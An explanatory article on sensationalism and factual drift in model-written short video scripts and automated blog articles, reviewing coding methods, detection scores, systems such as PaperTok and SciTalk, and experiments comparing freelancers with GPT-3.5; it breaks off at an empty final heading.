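# Sensationalism and factual drift in AI-written short scripts and automated blog articles

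## What do sensationalism and factual drift mean in a text written by a model?

Sensationalism is wording or selection that makes a matter seem more dramatic than its source supports. Factual drift occurs when a text contradicts its source, adds a statement with no basis in it, or omits something in a way that misleads. Both are much older than computers, but they now concern language models because people use these models to write short video scripts, social media posts and blog articles, often from a press release or research paper, and often with an instruction to hold the audience's attention.

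### Models, prompts and fine-tuning

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of writing to predict the next word, or piece of a word. Training adjusts billions of internal numbers until the model predicts well. To write, the model computes a probability for every possible next piece, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. If the model is given a source document, that text makes some continuations likelier than others, which is usually enough for a fair paraphrase. But the basic procedure does not check each new sentence against the document, so an article about a particular sleep study can include a statement that is common in articles about sleep but does not appear in the study.

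A prompt is the set of instructions and material that a user gives the model for one piece of writing, and it affects only that piece. Fine-tuning is further training that changes the model's internal numbers, and so its behaviour from then on. Developers do it with sample answers, or with ratings that reward some answers over others. An exaggerated line may therefore come from the model's training, from a prompt that asked for something viral, or from a person who made the script more dramatic before posting it, and readers can rarely tell which from the line alone.

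### Sensationalism and clickbait

Journalism scholars do not agree on a definition of sensationalism. *Towards a pragma-linguistic framework for the study of sensationalism in news headlines* (Molek-Kozakowska, 2013) treats it as a way of "packaging" news so that it appears more interesting, extraordinary and relevant than it may be. *Analyzing Sensationalism in News on Twitter (X)* (Khawar and Boukes, 2025) describes it as coverage that uses particular production features to trigger attention and emotion, and separates sensational topics, such as crime and disasters, from sensational form. For Twitter posts, it uses ten features of form, including hyperbole, questions, capitalized words, emojis, and "forward references" such as "This is why", which point to something the reader must click to see.

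Anyone can count such features from the post alone. Applying Molek-Kozakowska's definition requires knowing about the event, because the test is whether the headline makes it seem more extraordinary than it was. The same line can be sensational under one approach and not under the other.

Clickbait is a headline or opening that withholds or overstates information to win a click. The hook of a short video, the opening line meant to stop viewers from scrolling on, can work the same way. Michaluk, Kubita and colleagues (2026) point out in *Click It or Leave It* that clickbait headlines are not always false.

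Sensationalism and factual error can each occur without the other. *SENS-HEAD* (Chang, Kumar and Sangwan, 2025) pairs the sensational headline "Shocking! Man Survives Lightning Strike for the Third Time" with the plain "Man Survives Third Lightning Strike", which reports the same facts. *The Attention-Information Trade-Off* (Serra-Garcia, 2026) quotes a freelance writer's summary of a Danish registry study of vaccines, in which "this researcher diagnosed children with autism". The tone is flat, but the statement is wrong because the researchers diagnosed nobody.

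### Three kinds of drift

Contradiction and addition are visible in the text itself. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) treats them as separate errors in its guidelines for judging summaries. One error type covers a sentence that contradicts the source document, and another covers facts, opinions or biases that a reader cannot confirm from the document.

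Contradiction also comes in degrees. Writing about science often contradicts its source by making a stronger claim than the source does. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) describes a four-value scale of causal strength whose first three values, from weakest to strongest, are no stated relationship, correlation ("X is associated with Y"), and conditional causation ("X might cause Y under circumstance Z"). A text exaggerates when its claim ranks higher on this scale than the matching claim in the source.

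Misleading omissions are harder to identify, because a hundred-word script has to leave out most of a research paper, and most of what it leaves out does no harm. *RCMN* (2026), a taxonomy of misleading public discourse, offers a usable test. A message misleads to the extent that the interpretation it encourages differs from the one the evidence and context support, whether or not its statements are true.

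In *What's Left Unsaid?*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 6,000 news previews, each a headline with a picture. They had language models write down what a reader would gather from the preview alone and then from the full article, and judge whether the difference changed what kind of event it seemed to be. They kept only the cases on which two different models agreed. In one example, the preview suggests a coordinated crackdown on illegal actors, while the article focuses on public concern about aggressive operations that hit ordinary immigrants. The difference usually came from missing background rather than a complete change of frame.

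To count drift, a researcher needs something smaller than a whole text. Serra-Garcia adapted a method from the study of political communication for an experiment on incentives to attract attention. Coders first divide a text into information units, each a statement that conveys a single identifiable piece of information. They then compare every unit with the materials the writer had and give it one of these codes:

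- **Accurate in text**: the unit correctly describes information from the materials.
- **Inaccurate in text**: the unit is either wrong, for instance because it turns a correlation into a cause, or incomplete, because it leaves out something important.
- **Not in text**: the materials do not contain the information.

Factual drift is a departure from the source, so even a true statement can count as drift. Serra-Garcia's instructions to coders include an example. The Danish study found no association between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism. If a writer says that the vaccine does not cause autism, which is true, the coder marks the unit as wrong because it turns a correlational result into a causal claim. The code "Not in text" doesn't mean that a statement is false either. A remark that readers must have heard rumours about vaccines and autism gets that code because the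 materials don't mention rumours.

The codes match the kinds of drift only in part. "Wrong" corresponds to contradiction and "not in text" to addition, while "incomplete" catches an omission inside a unit. A statement that vanishes altogether leaves no unit behind to code. For that, one has to count from the source's side, as Deng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs*, do for summaries of novels. They use two ratios:

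- Faithfulness = units in the summary that the source supports ÷ all units in the summary
- Recall = key facts of the source that appear in the summary ÷ all key facts of the source

A one-sentence summary can score perfectly on faithfulness and close to zero on recall.

### An invented example: the sleep study

The following study does not exist. Its source passage has six units:

1. Sixty-two office workers at one company took part for four weeks.
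2. Each kept a diary of screen use in the hour before bed and of the time it took to fall asleep.
3. Workers who spent more than 30 minutes of that hour on a screen took 11 minutes longer to fall asleep, on average, than the rest.
4. The design was observational, which leaves open whether screens caused the difference.
5. The researchers did not measure stress, which may lead people both to use screens more and to sleep badly.
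6. They recommend a controlled trial before anyone gives advice on the strength of the result.

A plain summary might run as follows:

> In a four-week sleep study, 62 office workers at one company kept diaries of their screen use in the hour before bed and of how long they took to fall asleep. Those who spent more than 30 minutes of that hour on a screen took an average of 11 minutes longer to fall asleep than the others. The study was not designed to show whether the screens were the cause. The researchers want a controlled trial before anyone gives advice.

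It has five units, and all five are accurate in text. It drops the point about stress.

An attention-seeking script of the same passage also has six units:

| Unit of the script | Code | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Your phone is wrecking your sleep! | Inaccurate (wrong) | The source has a correlation, and this is a cause |
| Scientists tracked people for four weeks. | Inaccurate (incomplete) | No sample size, and no hint that all were office workers at one company |
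| The ones who spent more than half of their last hour before bed on a screen took 11 minutes longer to fall asleep, on average. | Accurate | Matches source unit 3 |
| That adds up to almost three days of lost sleep a year. | Not in text | The source has no yearly figure |
| Blue light makes your brain think it's noon. | Not in text | The source has nothing on mechanism |
| So tonight, leave your phone in the kitchen. | Not in text | The source gives no such advice |

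The counts come out like this:

| | Accurate in text | Inaccurate in text | Not in text | Source units conveyed in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain summary | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 of 6 |
| Script | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 of 6 |

Some of these codes are debatable. A strict coder could mark the kitchen advice as wrong, because the researchers wanted a trial before anyone gave advice. In Serra-Garcia's study, two coders who did not know the writers' incentives reviewed each summary and settled their differences by discussion. The score also depends on the measure. The vague line about scientists tracking people contains nothing false, so it would pass a faithfulness check, and the script would score two in six instead of one in six.

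The arithmetic in the added line about three days is right, since 11 minutes a night for 365 nights is 4,015 minutes, or about 2.8 days. But the source does not support the assumptions behind it, that the gap holds for every viewer on every night and that people who fall asleep later never wake later.

The missing units mislead readers at least as much as the inaccurate ones. The plain summary can safely omit the remark about stress, because readers still learn that the cause is unsettled. The script omits every limit on the finding (units 4, 5 and 6), so its one accurate sentence seems to prove the false one at the top.

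### Scoring sensationalism automatically

Coding headlines by hand is slow, so researchers have built programs that score them in bulk. For SENS-HEAD, Chang and colleagues started with 32,000 headlines from a public clickbait collection, removed those with inconsistent labels, and kept 30,424. GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, scored each headline from 0 (not at all sensational) to 4 (very sensational), and people reviewed the scores.

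Chang and colleagues then trained conventional classifiers to reproduce the labels from countable features of the wording. These included headline length, the share of common function words, punctuation, capitals, readability and emotional tone, along with lists of 594 superlatives and 160 hyperbolic terms. They report an F1 of about 0.66, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged headlines that are sensational, with recall, the share of sensational headlines that the classifier flags. One version classified 4,021 of 6,085 validation headlines correctly, or 66%, compared with the 53% that would result from labelling every headline "not sensational".

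The most influential features were the number of function words, headline length and negative sentiment. Chang and colleagues conclude that short headlines tend to be sensational, yet they also describe a plot in which the predicted score rises with the number of words. The labels also deserve some caution because the instructions steered GPT-4 towards hyperbole, exclamation marks and charged phrases. A good score on this test therefore means agreement with one model's reading of the wording.

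Michaluk and colleagues got better results on the related task of detecting clickbait. They defined 25 "informativeness measures", such as counts of superlatives, numbers and second-person pronouns, and combined 15 of them with embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Their classifier reached an F1 of 0.909. Embeddings alone reached 0.864 and the measures alone 0.821, though the comparison is imperfect because the versions also differed in embedding size or classifier type. Prompting a language model worked less well than the combined classifier. Gemini 3 Flash reached 0.84 with a few examples in the prompt, and GPT-4o-mini reached 0.71 with none.

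This success may come partly from recognizing house style. One of the collections Michaluk and colleagues used contains the same 32,000 headlines behind SENS-HEAD. According to Chang and colleagues, its clickbait labels are based on the outlet, so a BuzzFeed headline counts as clickbait and a Guardian headline does not.

None of these scores measures truth, and some of the cues reward the wrong thing. In an appendix, Michaluk and colleagues define a "Baitness" score as the average of four parts. Two of them are:

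- Eye-catch = (bait punctuation + 3 × share of capital letters + numbers) ÷ 3, with a ceiling of 1
- Curiosity = √[(second-person pronouns + 2 × superlatives + speculative words + bait words) ÷ 4], with a ceiling of 1

The speculative words are hedges such as "may" and "might". For the invented sleep study, the headline "Evening screen use delays sleep, study finds" is calm but wrong, and it scores almost nothing on either part. A careful, accurate headline would be "Heavier screen users took 11 minutes longer to fall asleep among 62 workers; stress may explain it". Its effect size and sample size count against it by raising eye-catch to about 0.67, and its hedge does the same by raising curiosity to 0.5. Together they add about 0.29 to the final score, out of a maximum of 1. A trained classifier sets its own weights for such cues and need not have this fault, but it cannot tell from the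 headlines alone which of the two is right.

*Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (Lai, 2026) cites earlier work in which style was a weaker indicator of whether an article was fake than of whether it was hyperpartisan. Stylistic features separated hyperpartisan from mainstream articles with an F1 of 0.78, but detected fake news with an F1 of only 0.46.

Using a language model as judge instead of word counts does not remove the problem. In *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) gave four Chinese models differently worded headlines about the same events. Emotional wording combined with an approximate number raised the models' severity ratings by 0.65 to 0.88 points on a five-point scale. When the models also received the article, that bias shrank by 54 to 80 percent. Lai found that two of four models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.2, flagged genuine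 entertainment news as fake more often than genuine hard news, by 10.1 and 8.8 percentage points. Rewriting the entertainment stories in a sober style made little consistent difference, so the models were reacting to something besides excited prose.

A score can measure drift only if it compares the text with its source. *RIGOURATE* (James, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) does this for research papers. It takes a claim, retrieves the relevant evidence from the body of the same paper, and rates how far the claim overstates that evidence. Even with access to the source, a model may not notice what is missing. In the tests by Li and colleagues, an 8-billion-parameter model given the full article correctly cleared 95% of the harmless previews but caught only 42% of the misleading ones. A model almost thirty times its size caught 76%.

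## How does a model turn a source into a 45-second script or a blog article?

Software that turns a research paper into a video script, or a keyword into a blog article, usually splits the job into steps. Each step has its own prompt and passes its output to the next. Any step can introduce exaggeration. The developers of several such systems have published their prompts or described them in detail, so readers can see which steps encourage exaggeration.

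### From paper to hook

Cristobal, Byeon and colleagues (2026), in *PaperTok*, describe a research prototype that turns an academic paper into a short video for platforms such as TikTok. They first interviewed eight science communicators and content creators, one of whom said that viewers decide within two seconds whether to keep watching. The interviewees liked openings that name a familiar annoyance or upset an expectation, and they wanted the ending to resolve whatever the opening had promised. Cristobal and colleagues wrote these preferences into a series of prompts for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, which works through the paper as follows:

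1. It extracts four findings, which must be concrete and relatable and have a clear impact on the real world.
2. It brainstorms four story ideas built on contradiction (the research against a common belief), surprise or irony, personal stakes ("Will this replace YOUR job?") or curiosity.
3. It turns the ideas into conversational hooks of at most 15 words, without jargon.
4. It rates the hooks for engagement, relevance and emotional appeal, and keeps the best four.
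5. It writes a complete script of eight scenes for each hook.
6. It reviews each script for coherence, conversational tone, abrupt endings and leftover jargon.

The user picks one of the four scripts, edits it if need be, and generates a voiceover and a video clip for each scene.

The slant can begin with the choice of findings. When a paper's central result is a null finding or a new method, the model may skip it for a side result that is easier to relate to daily life. The story ideas also add some pressure to slant the piece. Setting research against a common belief is honest when the paper contradicts one, but the model has to look for such angles in every paper it gets.

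Neither of the model's self-reviews compares the script with the paper, so a false claim could pass both. Cristobal and colleagues leave that comparison to the user, whom they expect to be a researcher. They reason that people who stake their own credibility will check the facts, since the video ends with a credit screen that names the paper's authors and the person who made the video.

### The word budget

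Each scene of a PaperTok script has 18 to 22 words, which gives the following budget:

| Scenes | Job | Words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hook | 18–22 |
| 2–3 | Context: the problem or setting, told simply | 36–44 |
| 4–5 | Findings, often through a metaphor or example | 36–44 |
| 6–7 | Relevance: why the viewer should care | 36–44 |
| 8 | Closing: answers the opening question or explains the opening claim | 18–22 |
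| All eight | | 144–176 |

What Cristobal and colleagues call a 45-second script runs to about a minute under their own limits. Eight scenes of six to seven seconds take 48 to 56 seconds, each clip has another half second of padding, and the credit screen adds two seconds. Even at that length, the narrator has to speak at least 180 words a minute, and the default voice instruction specifies "an influencer vibe with fast speech".

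A 45-second script has room for about 2% of the text of an 8,000-word paper. Much of what the model cuts, such as the literature review and the statistical tables, is no loss to a general viewer. But the template gives relevance as many words as the findings, and it has no scene for how many people took part, how the researchers got the result or what it leaves open. The model may still fit such details in, but they compete for space with the metaphor.

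The invented sleep study suggests that a short script can keep the caveats. Its plain summary takes 80 words and conveys five of the six source units. The two sentences that limit the finding take up 23 of those words, or about one scene. A writer with 144 words could keep the whole summary and have 64 left for a hook and a reason to care. Real papers are harder to summarize because many report several experiments with separate caveats. If the script has room for only one finding, the writer has to choose which to include, and viewers cannot see that choice.

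### A deleted hedge and an added question mark

To make the body of a PaperTok script sound conversational, Cristobal and colleagues tell the model to restructure complex sentences, and their example changes "The findings suggest..." to "This means...". Under this rule, "The findings suggest that evening screen use delays sleep" would become "This means evening screen use delays sleep", which removes both the hedge and the reminder that the claim comes from a study. Models tend to drop hedges when they summarise even without such an instruction.

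Another rule is to replace abstract terms with concrete ones, so "cellular devices" becomes "your iPhone". This makes the line easier to picture, but it turns a claim about phones in general into a claim about one brand and about the viewer's own phone.

For hooks, the model has to turn definite statements into questions, so "AI causes X" becomes "Could AI cause X?" Cristobal and colleagues say that a question lowers the risk of misrepresenting the research and keeps viewers watching for the answer.

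Viewers of the whole video hear a cautious question at the start and a confident "This means" in the middle, then see a closing scene that has to settle the matter. For the sleep study, nobody yet knows the answer to "Could your phone be keeping you awake?" The described rules allow the script to say so, but a template designed to end on a clear takeaway does not encourage it.

Viewers who scroll on after the hook hear only the question, which can also mislead them. Swann, Giuliano and Wegner (1982), in *Where Leading Questions Can Lead*, played recorded interviews to male undergraduates and asked them to rate the interviewee's personality on a seven-point scale, where higher scores meant more extroverted. Thirty-eight of them heard the questions but no answers. When the interviewer probed for extroversion, for example by asking how the interviewee would liven up a party, these listeners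 gave an average rating of 4.98. When the interviewer probed for introversion, the average was 3.77. Students who heard no interview at all gave an average of 4.40.

The listeners who heard only questions noticed that the questions were biased but still drew conclusions from them. Swann and colleagues attribute this to a rule of conversation by which people assume that speakers have grounds for what they ask. In a second experiment, the researchers told listeners that the interviewer's questions had come out of a fishbowl, and the questions on their own no longer had an effect. Viewers of a PaperTok video get no such warning, so they have no way of knowing that a hook is a question because a prompt required one.

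The comparison is imperfect because asking how someone livens up parties assumes that they do, whereas "Could AI cause X?" assumes much less. "Why is your phone keeping you awake?" would be a closer match. Kapferer, writing on rumours and denials, reports that innuendo persuaded people less than direct accusation but still left a negative impression, even when the source had low credibility. PaperTok's rule therefore probably makes hooks less misleading than flat claims would be. It also makes any remaining fault harder to count, because a coder who divides a script into statements has no statement to mark as wrong.

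### What researchers and viewers made of the scripts

In a study by Cristobal and colleagues, 18 researchers each made a video from one of their own papers, taking about 20 minutes on average. Sixteen used a generated script without changing a word. This is weak evidence that the scripts were generally accurate, because each researcher chose from four and the most common reason for their choice was accuracy. One took a script with a "less exciting" hook because everything in it was correct, which had "not been totally true" of the others. That researcher knew the paper well enough to reject the livelier scripts, but someone making a video from a stranger's paper might well have picked one of them.

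Nine of the 18 researchers thought the videos oversimplified their research, though they generally accepted this as a tradeoff for a short video. Most also noticed one or two clips with invented or irrelevant details. For example, a video about classrooms for children of mixed abilities included glittery butterflies, and one about stereotypes in AI models included chains.

The credit screen worked better as a signal than as a safeguard. All 18 researchers liked it, but some were uneasy about the words "Created by" next to their names. One felt "more like an approver", and another deleted their own name from the line because the AI had done the work. This reluctance matters if accuracy depends on people staking their reputation.

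Cristobal and colleagues also showed three videos about the same paper to the 18 researchers and to 100 members of the public recruited online. PaperTok made one. The second came from SciSpace, which narrates a scholarly summary over the paper's figures, and the third from PDFtoBrainrot, which reads a slang version over video game footage. On a five-point scale, viewers rated PaperTok's video the most engaging (3.91, against 2.94 for SciSpace and 2.92 for PDFtoBrainrot). They rated the PaperTok and SciSpace videos about equally accurate.

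The accuracy rating measures viewers' impressions. They stated how far they agreed that the information was accurate, and the procedure did not include reading the paper. Many linked credibility to videos that were easy to follow, engaging or polished, and some distrusted the SciSpace video because of its figures. One called them random charts that "might or might not be credible", although they came straight from the source. A confident, well-made script with an error could still rate well. Cristobal and colleagues do not report how many errors the scripts contained. Their evidence comes from papers on human-computer interaction and from participants who were mostly doctoral students and other early-career researchers.

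### SciTalk: feedback that rewards curiosity

*Stealing Creator's Workflow* (Park, Taneja and colleagues, 2025) describes SciTalk, a system that turns a scientific paper into a video without human involvement. It gives each step to an "agent", a language model with its own prompt and task. The agents that write and plan the video run on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. SciTalk uses editing software to assemble its visuals from the source paper's figures and screenshots, because models that generate video often get scientific details wrong.

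The script agent's prompt specifies an "Aggressive Hook", brief context, an "Intriguing Teaser" and a call to action. The hook must be a provocative question or surprising statement about the paper's "most striking or controversial finding". The teaser should hint at the method or result "without giving everything away", and the call to action sends viewers to the full paper. A headline that withheld its result like this would count as clickbait. Even if every statement in such a script were accurate, viewers who never open the paper would learn little more than its most controversial point.

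To improve its output, SciTalk has a model that processes images and text review the scenes of each video, and another agent then rewrites the prompts in response. The review form for scripts covers curiosity, clarity, and whether the talk makes viewers want to explore the full content, but not accuracy. Because the reviewing model was slow, Park and colleagues gave each reviewing agent only one item. For the script they chose curiosity, which the form defines by whether the hook captures interest immediately. The rewriting agent's instructions do mention accuracy, but it receives only the prompt and the feedback, so it can't check anything against the paper.

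Park and colleagues ran this loop five times for each of nine papers, which gave 45 videos. A model then scored every video, and so did human raters:

| | Model's scores | Human scores |
|---|---|---|
| Content accuracy | Highest at the third version | Minor fluctuations |
| Engagement | Generally rose, with a peak at the fourth version | Minor fluctuations |
| Readable text on screen | Fluctuated, with a slight decline for sound and picture overall | Fell from 3.8 to 2.2 out of 5 |
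| Match of speech and picture | Same | Fell from 4.2 to 2.7 out of 5 |

The human raters generally gave their best scores to the first version, before any feedback. Park and colleagues suggest that the later scripts grew longer and their subtitles denser, and that the model did not detect the clutter. For three papers that professional creators had already made into videos, people generally preferred the creators' versions, while the model rated SciTalk's higher for clarity.

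The results do not show that rewarding curiosity made the scripts less accurate. The scoring model's accuracy scores rose at first, and the human scores for accuracy barely changed. But both sets of scores are weak evidence either way. The scoring model worked from a summary of the paper instead of the full text, so it could miss any caveat the summary had dropped. The human raters were two of the research team's own annotators, and members of the same group had written four of the nine papers. Park and colleagues also switched off a final filter for flawed output, such as overlapping text, to see what the agents would do alone, which may have made the later versions look worse than necessary. They did not test the same loop with a reviewer that scores accuracy against the full paper, which would be a useful comparison.

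### Blog articles from a keyword

PaperTok and SciTalk start from a document, but many automated blogs start from only a topic or a search keyword. Google has published a tutorial, with full prompts, for a blog-writing agent that takes a technical topic from the user. One agent plans an outline with a title, an introduction, four to six sections and a conclusion. A second agent checks the outline and replies "ok" or "retry", and the planner gets up to three attempts. A writing agent then produces the article, with the same checks and limit on attempts. Finally, the system offers three alternative titles and two tweet-length hooks.

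Other developers also automate publication. On n8n, a platform for connecting online services into automatic workflows, users share templates for the whole process. *Generate SEO blog content with GPT-4, Perplexity & WordPress auto-publishing*, by tamure, includes a research step in which the search tool Perplexity collects information and citations. *Fully automate blog creation with GPT & publish to WordPress*, by Zakwan, describes a shorter process for turning a keyword into a post, with a prompt designed to produce posts that score above 90 on Rank Math, a tool that grades pages for search engines.

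| Step | Google | tamure | Zakwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | Typed in by the user | Keywords and search intent from a spreadsheet | One keyword at a time from a spreadsheet |
| Research | None | Perplexity, with citations | None described |
| Outline | Yes, with a check of its structure | Yes | None described |
| Draft | Yes, with a check of structure and clarity | Yes, section by section | Yes, 1,200 to 1,500 words or more |
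| Headline | Three extra titles and two hooks | Written by a model | Stored in the spreadsheet |
| Final edit | None | Readability, flow and links | Conversion to clean HTML |
| Comparison of draft with sources | None | None described | None described |
| Publication | Left to the user | WordPress draft, or HTML for manual use | WordPress, as a draft or live |

Google says its checkers catch "formatting or structural mistakes", so an article with an invented statistic in a well-organised section would pass. A model has probably seen plenty of sound training material on the tutorial's sample topics, such as why developers should use Docker for local databases, but it would be much less reliable on a study from last month. tamure promises "error-free content", but the final edit covers only readability and flow.

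The research step still helps because an editor can compare a draft from tamure's workflow with the citations that Perplexity found. An article from Zakwan's template may contain many errors, but they aren't factual drift in the strict sense, because the model had no source to depart from. A fact-checker would have to find the evidence from scratch.

Saving the article as a draft lets a person check it before readers see it, but at high volume that person may not have time to check every article. In June 2024 a reporter at 404 Media paid $365.63 for a site on which ChatGPT rewrote other outlets' technology stories. The site published 53 articles in one day without further effort from the reporter. As far as the reporter could tell, the articles were accurate. Checking each one for ten minutes would have taken almost nine hours.

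Giving the model a full source does not remove errors either. *Sci-Surf* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that writes daily blog-style digests of new computer science papers, using each paper's full text, figures and tables. Another language model compared 1,000 digests with the papers. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the writer, the checking model found an average of 0.22 critical errors (substantial misrepresentations) and 0.76 minor errors per digest. Working from PDFs instead of cleanly structured text raised these averages to 0.43 and 0.86. Two versions of the Qwen model made more than two critical errors per digest.

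The field that Sci-Surf covers produces 300 to 500 new papers a day. At 0.22 critical errors per digest, digests of all these papers would contain 66 to 110 critical errors a day. This estimate depends on the checking model, whose judgements correlated only moderately (0.61) with those of three human readers on a sample of 90 digests. PaperTok uses the same writing model and also starts from PDFs, but its error rate could be quite different because Guo and colleagues asked the model for an orderly explanation of the paper, not a hook.

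Their comparison was part of an evaluation, and they describe no such check before a digest goes out to users. *CoWriter* (2026), a system in which a person and a model write a document together, includes a check at the outline stage. The model notes which claims in the source support each section and checks that every section has support. The user has to confirm the outline before drafting starts, or explicitly ask to skip ahead. This would catch a section on blue light in an article about the sleep study, because the source has nothing on it, but would not catch a sentence that the model later writes too strongly in a section the source does support.

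## Does a request for attention-grabbing text make a model less accurate?

The prompts behind PaperTok and SciTalk ask for many things at once, so their scripts cannot show what the request for attention does by itself. Serra-Garcia tested this with freelance writers, and then with a language model, by keeping the source the same and changing only the request. Both conveyed less of the research when asked to attract attention, but neither made clearly more outright errors. Studies of newer models are harder to interpret because most measure a text's tone or appeal instead of its accuracy, or ask the model to persuade people, which is a different task.

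### An experiment with 149 freelancers

In early 2023 and early 2024, Serra-Garcia hired 149 writers who advertised either social media copy or research summaries on Fiverr, a freelance marketplace. Each summarized four research papers from a pool of eight on cancer, sleep, vaccines and climate, usually for $20. For each paper, the writer received the abstract, the press release and a link to the full text, and had to write a headline and three sentences. One writer submitted the same summary twice, which left 595 summaries.

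The writers worked under one of three sets of instructions, each with a possible $5 tip:

- **Inform**: provide accurate information. The writer earned the tip if a test reader could answer questions about the research.
- Win **clicks**: make readers want to read more. The writer earned the tip if a test reader chose to do so.
- Go **viral**: get the summary shared as often as possible. The writer earned the tip if a test reader expected it to be among the most shared. Rewarding predicted shares avoided spreading misleading posts.

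Summaries written to inform had 5.5 information units on average, of which coders marked 4.3 as accurate, 0.35 as inaccurate and 0.84 as not in the materials. Writers who wanted clicks included 0.61 fewer accurate units and 0.62 more that were not in the materials. Writers who wanted to go viral included 0.82 fewer accurate units and 0.87 more that were not in the materials. The number of inaccurate units stayed between 0.35 and 0.39.

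In effect, the writers replaced facts about the research with their own material, much of which introduced the topic or made it relevant to the reader. Of the summaries written to inform, 15% appealed directly to readers, with phrases such as "you will learn how to sleep better". That share rose to about 32% in summaries written for clicks and 41% in those written for viral sharing. The share that described the study's sample fell from 48% to 39% and 34%, respectively.

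One of the papers linked diets high in refined carbohydrates to insomnia in postmenopausal women. A writer paid to inform used the headline "Consumption of Refined Carbohydrates Linked to Insomnia in Postmenopausal Women". A writer paid for clicks opened with "Could Your Dinner Be Keeping You Awake?" and advised a light, protein-based snack before bed instead of a high-carbohydrate dinner. The second summary omits that all participants were postmenopausal women and that randomised trials are still needed.

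Advice like this complicates the finding that errors did not rise, because many readers would call unsupported health advice an error however the study coded it. In a separate analysis, Serra-Garcia recorded whether each summary drew an incorrect implication, for example by telling readers to change their diet because of a correlation. Among summaries written to inform, 29% did. The share was 12 percentage points higher among those written to go viral, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

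The coding also treats the press release as part of the source, so an exaggeration copied from it would count as accurate. The writers knew from a consent form that they were in a study, which may have made them more careful than usual, so Serra-Garcia compared their headlines with real ones about the same papers. Of the headlines written for clicks or shares, 44% were accurate, compared with 60% on news sites, 50% on blogs and 31% of posts on Twitter. In every group, most of the others contained material from outside the source, and few were outright inaccurate.

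### What readers learned and what they wrongly inferred

Serra-Garcia next tested what people learned from the summaries. In one experiment, 1,043 people in the United States read a summary of each paper and answered questions about its finding, sample, method and conclusion, with the summary still in front of them. Those who read summaries written to inform got 57% right. Scores were 5.5 points lower for summaries written for clicks and 6.8 points lower for those written to go viral. Scores fell most on questions about the sample, from 51% to 38%.

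Other readers saw a list of eight summaries and could click on any of them to learn more. They clicked on 20% of the summaries written to inform, 25% of those written for clicks and 24% of those written to go viral. The increase for summaries written to go viral appeared in only one of two experiments. Readers who clicked received the same materials as the writers and answered about 80% of the questions correctly.

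More clicks can therefore make up for thinner summaries, but here they did so only partly. Of every 100 people shown a summary written to inform, 20 clicked and could answer about 82% of the questions, while the other 80 could answer 57%, for an average of 62%. When the summary was written for clicks, 25 clicked, but the other 75 could answer only about 51.5%, which lowered the average to roughly 59%. About a third of readers would have had to click to bring the average back to 62%. The loss would be larger on a platform where few people follow links.

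Summaries that leave out details can also create false beliefs, even when every statement in them is true. If a script about the invented sleep study gives only the 11-minute difference, viewers do not learn who took part and will naturally assume the result applies to people in general, including themselves. The result then starts to sound like something a doctor would want them to act on.

Serra-Garcia found some evidence for each of these steps. Among readers who gave a wrong answer about a study's sample, those who had seen attention-seeking summaries were about 3 percentage points more likely to choose a group closer to the general US population than the actual sample was. Vague information seemed to mislead readers more than no information, perhaps because readers who are told nothing about the sample make varied guesses, while a phrase such as "women" for "postmenopausal women" steers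 them towards a particular mistake.

In another experiment, 501 people read summaries and then judged whether doctors officially recommend five behaviours. Doctors do recommend one of them, the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. The other four, which included sleeping in a rocking bed and taking vitamin A against skin cancer, were based on early evidence. Overall, people who read summaries written for clicks were more inclined to think the behaviours were recommended, to encourage others to adopt them and to adopt them themselves. Summaries written to go viral had a similar but statistically unclear effect.

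The instructions to the writers explain only a small part of these false beliefs. Even among people who read summaries written to inform, between 50% and 72% thought that the dietary changes and the rocking bed were official recommendations. The difference between the informative and clickbait summaries was also probably larger than it would be for typical ones, because Serra-Garcia chose informative summaries that had left readers with above-median knowledge and clickbait summaries that had received above-median clicks.

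### The same papers, summarised by GPT-3.5

In February and March 2023, Serra-Garcia gave the same materials to GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model. One version of the prompt asked for a headline and three sentences that were "informative", another for ones that "will interest readers in reading more", and a third for ones that "will be shared on social media". The model wrote 15 summaries of each paper for each version, 360 in all.

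| Average units per summary | Accurate in text | Inaccurate in text | Not in text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelancers: inform | 4.3 | 0.35 | 0.84 |
| Freelancers: clicks | about 3.7 | 0.35–0.39 | about 1.5 |
| Freelancers: viral | about 3.5 | 0.35–0.39 | about 1.7 |
| GPT-3.5: inform | 5.18 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| GPT-3.5: interest readers | 4.85 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| GPT-3.5: get shared | 4.58 | 0.24 | 0.11 |

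GPT-3.5 also conveyed fewer accurate units when asked to attract attention, though only the drop for social media sharing was statistically clear. Unlike the freelancers, it added almost nothing in place of the missing units, and its summaries shrank from 118 words to 106 and 99. About 93% of the units in its attention-seeking summaries were accurate, compared with 78% in the summaries that freelancers wrote to inform.

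The average number of errors rose from 0.15 per summary to 0.24 when the prompt asked for something people would share, or one extra error in every 11 summaries. With 120 summaries per prompt, chance could explain the difference, so the experiment neither demonstrates an increase nor rules out a small one.

Readers answered 68% of questions correctly after reading GPT-3.5's informative summaries, 66% after those meant to interest them and 63% after those meant for sharing. Only the drop to 63% was statistically significant. Even that score was higher than the 57% for freelancers' informative summaries, though the two scores came from different groups of readers. Asking GPT-3.5 to interest readers raised clicks from 17% to 22%, the same five-point gain as for the freelancers, with little loss of overall knowledge. As with the freelancers, readers learned less about the details of the sample.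 Correct answers about it fell from 69% after informative summaries to 62% after those meant to interest readers and 61% after those meant for sharing.

GPT-3.5 is now an old model, and the prompts were mild. Neither attention-seeking prompt used "viral", "clickbait" or anything as strong as SciTalk's "Aggressive Hook". When Serra-Garcia asked the model what text for social media should have, its list included a call to action, yet coders found none in its summaries. A stronger prompt might have produced more of the attention-seeking style, and perhaps more of its faults. Current models could do better or worse on this test, and there seems to be no equivalent count of accurate and inaccurate units for them.

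### Engaging rewrites and emotional prompts

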